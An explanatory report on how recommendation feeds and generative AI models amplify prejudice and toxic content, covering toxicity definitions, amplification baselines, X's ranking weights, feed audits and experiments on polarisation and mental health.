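# How AI systems amplify prejudice and toxic content, and how well developers' countermeasures work

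## What do prejudice, toxicity and amplification mean in AI systems?

Two kinds of AI system carry prejudice and abuse to large audiences. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or adverts each user sees. Generative models, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, produce new text or images on request. Critics accuse both kinds of bias, toxicity and amplifying the worst of their source material. Researchers use "bias", "toxicity" and "amplification" each in several senses, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

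### How a feed chooses and how a model learns

Social media platforms have far more posts than anyone could read, so a feed's software first gathers candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, these come from both accounts the user follows and the rest of the platform, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, which describes the feed's code. A trained model then estimates the chance that the user will like, reply to or share each candidate. It bases these estimates on records of past behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) explains that most such systems predict a user's reaction from how similar users treated similar posts.

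In the last step, the software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the products, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top, a method called engagement-based ranking. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

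A hypothetical example shows why people worry about ranking posts by predicted engagement. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photograph with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insult aimed at the other political party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks above the photograph. This happens even though nobody at the company asked for insults and the formula has no term for hostility. Audits can test whether real feeds behave this way.

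Generative models are built differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers collect material from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, while an image model is trained on pictures paired with captions.

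Next comes preference training, in which people or other AI models judge which answers are better, and further training rewards the model for producing answers like those. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, usually adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) and often filters that block harmful requests or replies. Prejudice can enter at any of these stages. Web text contains stereotypes, the people who judge answers have their own views, and a filter can wrongly flag a dialect as abuse.

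### Kinds of bias and kinds of harm

The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* defines bias as the systematic favouring of some groups, perspectives or outcomes over others. Bias is overt when a system states a prejudice about a named group, for instance by agreeing that people of a certain nationality are lazy. It is covert when it shows only in associations or decisions, as when a model suggests lower-status jobs to people who write in a certain dialect, though nobody has mentioned race.

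The distinction between overt and covert bias comes from psychology, where people who report egalitarian views often still show biased associations on indirect tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple statistical models that record only which words tend to occur together reproduce many of the associations that people show. A language model can therefore acquire a covert bias from lopsided text alone, without any attitude or intention. Preference training, which works on answers that raters can see and dislike, reduces overt bias but does not appear to affect covert bias, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026).

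Researchers commonly divide the harms of bias into harms of allocation and harms of representation, a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017 and that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains with examples. A harm of allocation deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan, a home or, for people whose living depends on an audience, visibility in a feed. A harm of representation lies in how a system portrays a group. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women affects what people believe about who doctors are, even though it denies nobody a job.

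Representational harms often lead to allocational harms, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) points out, and the distinction between them is not always clear. For example, speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers. *AI Insights* classifies this as a representational harm, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* has a separate category for systems that work less well for some groups. Measuring allocational harms also requires deciding what counts as equal treatment, and the available statistical fairness criteria conflict.

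Direct abuse of a person is different from prejudice, and either can occur without the other. A chatbot can call its user worthless without expressing any prejudice, and an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman reproduces a stereotype without abusing anyone. The difference matters for measurement because tools that look for rude words can miss stereotypes expressed in polite language.

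### Why toxicity has no neutral definition

Most toxicity figures in the research literature depend on Perspective, a toxicity classifier (a model that scores text for toxicity). Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers used it to moderate comments, AI developers to clean training data, and researchers to evaluate the resulting models. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

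For its Perspective API, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found problems with nearly every part of this definition. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from feeds made people spend less time there, so some toxic posts evidently keep people reading. The raters who labelled Perspective's training data could also mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the public definition requires that it also be likely to drive people out.

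Other researchers define toxicity differently. In *CausalDetox* (2026), raters looked for hate speech, slurs, threats, harassment and language that demeans people for their identity. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of a site where programmers share code, separates hostility towards a person from harsh criticism of the work, which can count as non-toxic if it stays professional. "This function is garbage" might well be toxic under Jigsaw's definition, but hardly so under the other two.

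Jigsaw's Perspective scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, but the scores are less objective than they look. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a score reflects the model's confidence on an artificial mixture of half toxic and half harmless text. It doesn't measure how severe the text is or how many readers would object to it. Early versions gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man", and one insult scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes, which makes studies hard to compare. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, is a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models. When researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

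People's judgments of toxicity vary with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). More conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

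Raters' identities, as well as their beliefs, affect what they label as toxic. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither, and found statistically significant differences in how the pools labelled comments about those identities. People inside a group may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, or a friendly use of a reclaimed slur that outsiders mistake for abuse.

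For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. Some labels also changed when the comments before and after a post were added. The posts and comments were synthetic and the raters all lived in the United States, so the 27.5% figure doesn't estimate disagreement over ordinary online posts, but it does show that an average label can hide a lot of disagreement. In practice, "toxic" means whatever a given classifier or set of raters labels as toxic, and a toxicity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

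### Amplification depends on the baseline

Once a study has settled what to count, amplification is a simple ratio:

amplification = (rate in the system's output − rate in the baseline) ÷ rate in the baseline

In an invented example, 4 in every 100 posts are hostile in the baseline and 5 in every 100 are hostile in the feed. Amplification is then (5 − 4) ÷ 4, or 25%. It is also correct to call this an increase of one percentage point, which sounds much smaller.

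The hard part of measuring amplification is choosing the baseline. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical treatment of how platforms distribute attention, calls amplification hard to pin down for this reason. If the invented feed still shows 5 hostile posts per 100, and 2 in 100 of all public posts on the platform are hostile, then amplification is 150% relative to all public posts. If last year's ranking system also showed 5, amplification relative to that system is zero.

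Studies of feeds usually use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, as their baseline. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) had an unusually good baseline for *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed, and by the time of the study this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. An amplification of 0% meant that personalised users were just as likely as this group to see a given set of tweets, and 100% meant they were twice as likely. People on the chronological feed still saw what personalised users had chosen to share, so the researchers expected their figures to understate the algorithm's effect.

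A chronological baseline accounts for whom a person follows, but not for which of those accounts' posts the person would rather see. If a feed shows more angry posts than the baseline, the algorithm may be exploiting users' reflexive reactions or showing them what they actually prefer. To distinguish these possibilities, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like those in each feed.

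*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts see with what politically balanced ones see. This works well for finding differences between audiences, but it cannot detect anything that the platform boosts equally for everyone, because the balanced accounts see the boost too.

The natural baseline for a generative model is its training data, but whether the model appears to amplify bias can depend on which training examples are used. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion with prompts for people in 62 occupations. Women made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, compared with 25% of the engineers in its training images. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to training images whose captions, like the prompts, did not mention gender. Women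 made up 10% of the engineers in those images too. The captions matter because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender was stated in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

The researchers measure amplification as the change, in percentage points, in how far an occupation lies from an even split, rather than as the ratio above. For engineers, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points against all the training images and 40 − 40 = 0 against the matched ones. Across all occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 when they used captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender.

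The right baseline depends on the question. The matched captions are the better test of whether the model distorts what it learned. But someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten may care more about how the pictures compare with the actual workforce. If women held 15% of engineering jobs (an invented figure), pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women would under-represent them by a third, whatever the share of women in the captions.

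Under the usual technical definition, which *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) sets out, a model amplifies bias only if its rates differ from those in its training data. A model that reproduces a stereotype at the same rate as its training data scores zero for amplification. It can still do harm, because it may repeat the stereotype to millions of people, and its output may end up in the training data of later models. *AI Insights* also calls this amplification, but it concerns the stereotype's reach, which a ratio of rates does not measure.

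### Reading effect sizes

Many experiments measure outcomes as ratings on scales of different lengths, so they report the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), rather than a ratio or percentage points. The SD measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.26 points, or 0.30 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves the average case from the middle of the baseline group to above about 58% of it.

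An effect in SDs does not translate directly into a percentage of amplification. In the earlier example, hostile posts in a feed rise from 4 in 100 to 5, an amplification of 25%. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 4% of the time, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.196. One extra hostile post per 100 is therefore an effect of 0.01 ÷ 0.196, or roughly 0.05 SD, which is a quarter the size of a "small" effect.

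## Do recommendation feeds show people more hostile content?

X's recommendation feed does show people more hostile content, though the increase is modest in absolute terms. Two audits, one of real users in 2023 and one of automated accounts in 2024, found more anger and toxicity in the feed that X ranks by predicted engagement than in a chronological feed. The 2024 audit found one or two extra toxic posts in every hundred. Evidence about other platforms is more limited, and some of the evidence on YouTube suggests the opposite.

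### How a heavy weight on replies lifts an insult

X publishes much of its ranking code, so readers can follow the calculation with real weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of a 2026 version, traces one request for a feed. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, and a model makes about sixty predictions for each. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. A few are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The post's score is the weighted sum of these predictions.

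A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Reactions that X wants to avoid have negative weights, such as −234 for a report. The weights differ so much partly because some actions are rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score.

Suppose the candidate posts include a recipe and a taunt aimed at supporters of a political party. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's.

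| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 12% | 0.5% | (0.5 × 0.12) + (5 × 0.005) = 0.085 |
| Taunt | 3% | 3% | (0.5 × 0.03) + (5 × 0.03) = 0.165 |

This user is four times as likely to like the recipe as the taunt, but the taunt scores almost twice as high. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the recipe would score higher, at 0.0625 to the taunt's 0.03.

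The penalty for reports can reverse the order again, moving the taunt below the recipe once the predicted chance of a report passes about 1 in 2,900. But that prediction is specific to the viewer, so the same taunt may rank low in the feed of someone who often reports abuse and stay near the top for someone who enjoys arguing. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5) is wrong because the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received.

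The software then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score, so that one account can't fill the screen. When two users follow each other, the weight on replies to their original posts rises from 5 to 20. The top 50 posts go to a separate system that can hide or remove posts, and that applies stricter rules to strangers' posts than to those from accounts the user follows. Up to 35 posts reach the user.

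### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a well-known change of this kind in January 2018, when it shifted weight in its News Feed from passive signals such as clicks to active ones such as shares and reactions. It called the new goal "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that became public in 2021 show that the software also boosted posts a user was likely to reshare, because friends might then react to them and reshare them.

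Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, built a mathematical model of what such a change does. Users want to know about a disputed question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and the true answer is a point on a line. Every user and every news item has a position on that line, and both cluster around the truth in a bell curve. Users mostly click on items from their own side and on items near the top of the page. They "highlight" an item, meaning that they like or share it, only if it is close to their own view. The platform ranks items by popularity:

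popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The platform chooses η (eta), the extra weight on a highlight. The model also assumes, in line with earlier research on political sharing, that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version, a user whose view is d SDs from the centre has a probability of 1 − e^(−d²/2) of being willing to highlight anything. That gives 0% for a user at the exact centre, 39% at one SD and 86% at two SDs.

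Suppose a moderate article and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but 5 readers highlight the moderate article and 20 highlight the extreme one. Each click adds one point to an article's score and each highlight adds η points. Both articles score 100 when η is zero, but raising η to 10 gives the moderate article 150 and the extreme one 300. The extreme article then moves up the page, where it gets more clicks and then more highlights. Total engagement rises, which benefits the platform, but what people read moves further from the truth and the two sides read increasingly different things. The sides move even further apart if the platform also gives each its own ranking.

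This result depends on who shares. If moderates were as willing to highlight items as everyone else, a higher η would lift items near the truth, because most users' views are near it. Germano and colleagues expect this for topics such as hotel reviews, where people with strong opinions don't share more often than others. They expect the harmful result for political news, and propose a tax on each highlight to make a high η less profitable.

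Germano and colleagues tested the model with Ipsos surveys of 26,558 Italians between June 2017 and June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after Facebook's change. The share who placed themselves outside the moderate centre (36% before the change) rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users, or about 0.1 standard deviations (SD). Affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the others, rose by about 0.12 SD more. Germano and colleagues describe this second effect as "0.9 of a standard deviation", but their results table gives a rise of 0.067 on a measure with an SD of 0.57, which is 0.12 SD.

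The timing fits the theory. Before the change, internet users were no more likely than other people to hold non-moderate views, and a gap appeared from the third month after it. The result also holds when the researchers leave out January to March 2018, the run-up to an Italian election. However, the survey had no question about Facebook, so the researchers used internet use as a proxy, reasoning that about 60% of Italians used the platform.

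American surveys by the Pew Research Center asked which platforms people used. Compared with users of other social media, Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, depending on the statistical controls. Pew ran only six of these surveys, at uneven intervals over three and a half years.

The Italian and American data both describe people's opinions, not the contents of their feeds. They are consistent with Facebook starting to show more extreme posts, but anything else that affected internet or Facebook users differently from other people in early 2018 could have produced the same pattern. Extreme posts also aren't necessarily hostile. Measuring hostility directly requires examining the posts in people's feeds.

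### What Twitter users saw in February 2023

Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while a cover over the page kept them from reading them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, without being told which feed it came from.

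Readers judged the people who wrote the tweets in the ranked feed to be angrier, by 0.47 SD, close to a medium effect. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and showed more out-group animosity (hostility towards the other political side), each by 0.24 SD. Sadness and anxiety rose by similar amounts. Labels from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, showed differences in the same direction.

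Participants said they wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's overall (by 0.06 SD), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. People evidently spend time reading and replying to political posts that they would rather not have seen.

But users objected more to attacks on their own side than to attacks on the other side. The researchers re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much that user wanted to see them. Hostile tweets became less common, and almost all of the decrease was in attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as frequent as in Twitter's ranking.

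The audit covers only one moment and the top ten tweets, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and tweet authors may learn to write what it ranks highly. If they do, some of the algorithm's effect is already present in the chronological feed, and the measured gap understates that effect.

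### AI-driven accounts on X in November 2024

Recruiting people is expensive, and researchers can't control how they behave. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used 1,120 automated accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran each account as one of 14 fictional Americans whose age, education, politics and other traits came from census and survey data. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account opened X eight times a day. Half the sessions used the ranked "For You" feed and half the chronological "Following" feed. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, then scored the posts.

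Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, a relative increase of 39%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 14% to 70%, so it is much more certain that toxic posts were more common in the ranked feed than how much more common they were. Posts that set social groups against each other in a moral conflict made up 14.0% of the chronological feed and about 18.5% of the ranked one, a relative increase of 32%.

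These averages hide a large difference between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts:

| Kind of post | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Sets groups against each other | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

All of the average increase in toxic posts came from the left-leaning accounts, and it isn't clear why. Each percentage is relative to that group's own chronological feed, so a large figure can reflect a low starting point as well as a big rise. Right-leaning posts rose by about the same proportion in both groups' feeds, which looks more like a general boost than an attempt to match each user's politics.

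Automated accounts avoid a problem with studying real users, whose political views researchers often infer from likes and shares that the feed has already influenced. Morosini and colleagues fixed each account's politics before it opened X. They also changed the age, gender or location that an account presented to X while keeping its instructions the same. On average these changes made no reliable difference, although some fictional users did get different posts, and the direction of the difference varied between users.

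The drawback of using GPT-4o in place of a person is that its habits may have shaped the feeds X built for it. Its instructions nudged it to react to at least one post in five. The accounts were also new, and the weeks around a presidential election are not typical. The 39% is the effect of choosing "For You", which includes posts from strangers, over "Following", which does not. Part of that effect could come from strangers' posts being more toxic, whatever order X puts them in.

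The two audits make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Milli and colleagues studied real people with established accounts but saw each feed only briefly, while Morosini and colleagues followed artificial users for more than three weeks. The audits took place nearly two years apart, measured hostility differently and tested different versions of the feed, but both found more hostility in the ranked feed.

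### X has since replaced its ranking model

Both audits describe systems that X no longer uses in the same form. In April 2023, soon after Milli and colleagues collected their data, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* (helloai, 2026) describes that older system as a patchwork of services with hundreds of hand-designed features. The older system gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about −369 to a report.

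On 20 January 2026 X released code for a new ranking system. CGTN reported in *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) that the system uses the same type of neural network as Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI. According to xAI's description of a later version, from May 2026, the company has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, and the model works from the user's engagement history. The final score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, though, and people still choose the weights.

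The incentive in the worked example therefore remains, but we can't use the 2023 and 2024 figures to determine how much hostility the current feed adds. The published code can't settle the question either. Morosini and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify the system without the trained model and X's live data, and that the patterns audits look for often come from what a system optimises rather than from any readable line of code.

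### Do people go looking for extreme material?

Evidence from outside X is more mixed. An experiment in India, which Germano and colleagues cite, also linked recommendation algorithms to more toxic content. The best-known worry about YouTube is the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to politically extreme ones. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. On this account, YouTube mainly serves extreme videos to people who already want them.

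This is a serious objection to studies that treat the number of people watching extreme videos as evidence against the recommender. It applies less to the 2023 Twitter audit, which compared two feeds for the same person with the same followed accounts. Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of independent choice, because people may subscribe to channels they first found through recommendations.

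In persona tests, another approach, researchers invent users, give them interests and record what each platform recommends. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, created six such users for *From Bad to Worse* (2023). Two of them were 14 years old. All six searched Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube for the same 50 terms, which ranged from conspiracy theories such as "Flat Earth" to ordinary video games, and followed or liked top results. Over the next 30 days, three of the users clicked on the platforms' recommendations and the other three did not.

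Facebook, Instagram and Twitter recommended antisemitic content to all six, and much more of it to those who clicked. Instagram suggested one account that described itself as National Socialist 15 times to a 14-year-old. YouTube recommended no antisemitic videos to any of them. Its recommendations reflected the search terms but were harmless. For example, one of its most frequent suggestions to the 14-year-old who clicked was a comic rap battle between Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

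These tests show that a platform will recommend such material to an account with a certain history, even a child's account. They can't show how often this happens to real users, and ADL acknowledges that its invented users may not behave like real ones. The tests also can't measure amplification, because they include no chronological feed or users with neutral interests for comparison. On Facebook, most of the antisemitic material appeared during account setup, when the researchers entered the invented users' search terms and followed the top results, so the problem there is with search more than with the feed.

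YouTube's lead over the other platforms is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers recorded different things on each. On Instagram they logged suggested accounts, including some whose posts attracted antisemitic comments. On YouTube they logged individual videos on the home page, which is a narrower measure.

Even so, the YouTube result suggests that a recommender can follow a user's interests without recommending hatred. YouTube banned Holocaust denial and the promotion of Nazi ideology in 2019, and ADL credits it with progress in keeping such material out of recommendations. This success may not extend to other kinds of harmful content. *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project's summary of the same tests, appears alongside the group's finding from three months earlier that YouTube had steered young gamers' accounts towards videos about guns and school shootings.

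## Does hostile content in a feed change what people think and do?

Hostile posts make people angrier while they read and slightly colder towards the other political party, though some large experiments found no effect on attitudes. Removing toxic posts doesn't reliably make users feel better, and in one 2026 experiment their mental health got worse. It is harder to say whether feeds contribute to violence, because much of the evidence comes from investigations of atrocities, where nobody could run a controlled comparison.

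### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some had to switch feeds and others did not. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

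The table compares people who switched with people who kept their original feed. All changes are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
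| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD to the right. Switching it off moved them 0.02 SD, also to the right. The group that had it switched off was three times as large as the other, so the researchers would easily have detected an equal shift to the left. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The shift from switching the algorithm on came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

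Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because people followed new accounts and kept following them. X's algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did. Someone who follows an activist they found in the algorithmic feed will still see that activist's posts after switching back to the chronological feed.

The researchers tested this by examining what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no such difference. Only 599 participants supplied feed data at that stage, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to new content,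 which could explain part of the asymmetry.

This is only indirect evidence about hostility. The researchers classified posts as conservative or liberal, not as hostile or civil, and polite posts can persuade people too.

### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments that changed users' feeds. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a New York University research centre that took part.

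In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. A second experiment removed reshared posts, which cut political news but increased uncivil content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. This had no effect on polarisation either.

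A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users. For the treated group, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which cut such posts from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

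These results are compatible with the shift on X. Meta's participants were already using a ranked feed, and the experiments switched it off or altered it. The part of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off also found no effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), calls the two sets of findings complementary. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook and became less polarised, though those people lost access to the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

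The platforms also differ in how much political content users see. About half the posts in the X study were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. Changing the ranking affects much less political content when most of the feed is family news and hobbies.

The Meta experiments are a weak test of the effects of hostile content in particular. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or about one fewer uncivil post a day. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the chronological-feed experiment, so the comparison group's feed did not use the usual algorithm throughout.

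### Raising and lowering partisan animosity

A better test changes only the hostile posts in a feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their "For You" feed to a language model before they saw it. The model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

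The experiment lasted ten days. The researchers left feeds unaltered for the first three days to get a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100.

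| | Hostile posts reduced | Hostile posts increased |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger while reading (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while reading (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The effect on warmth was similar for Democrats and Republicans, but its size is uncertain. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years' growth in American polarisation, though polarisation grows by less than a point a year on this scale. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. When participants later described their emotions over the whole week, the researchers found no significant difference.

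The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the next day. A longer experiment suggests that altered feeds can keep having an effect for months, though a very small one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five altered rankings or the platforms' usual one for six months. On average, the altered rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was precise enough to detect an effect of that size on affective polarisation and found none. However, it moved posts according to the politics of their source, not their hostility.

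Hostile feeds can also change what people believe about other users. In an experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, William Brady and colleagues gave some participants a feed ranked by predicted engagement and others a chronological one. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that people with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

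Neither experiment found much change in behaviour. The Bluesky users did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared over eight weeks, and the X users in the ten-day experiment did not repost or reply at different rates. The clearest change in behaviour was in Gauthier and colleagues' study, where people followed new accounts.

### Hiding toxic posts made mental health worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding hostile posts worsened people's mental health. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. This cut the toxic share of what people saw in their feeds from 7.75% to 0.05%. Participants completed standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before the experiment and again after six weeks.

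Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms were 0.15 SD worse for those whose feeds had toxic posts removed. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people above the usual cutoff for moderate depression rose by 10 percentage points. This last increase is surprisingly large, because if depression scores followed a bell curve and everyone's score shifted by the average of 0.16 SD, at most about 6% of people would cross any one cutoff. Either some people's symptoms worsened by much more than the average, or chance inflated the figure.

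Some members of the comparison group had a similar number of posts hidden at random, and their symptoms were no worse than those of people who had nothing hidden. This rules out the explanation that any interference with a feed upsets people. The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit (0.01 SD), compared with 0.17 SD for heavy Facebook users and 0.21 SD for heavy X users.

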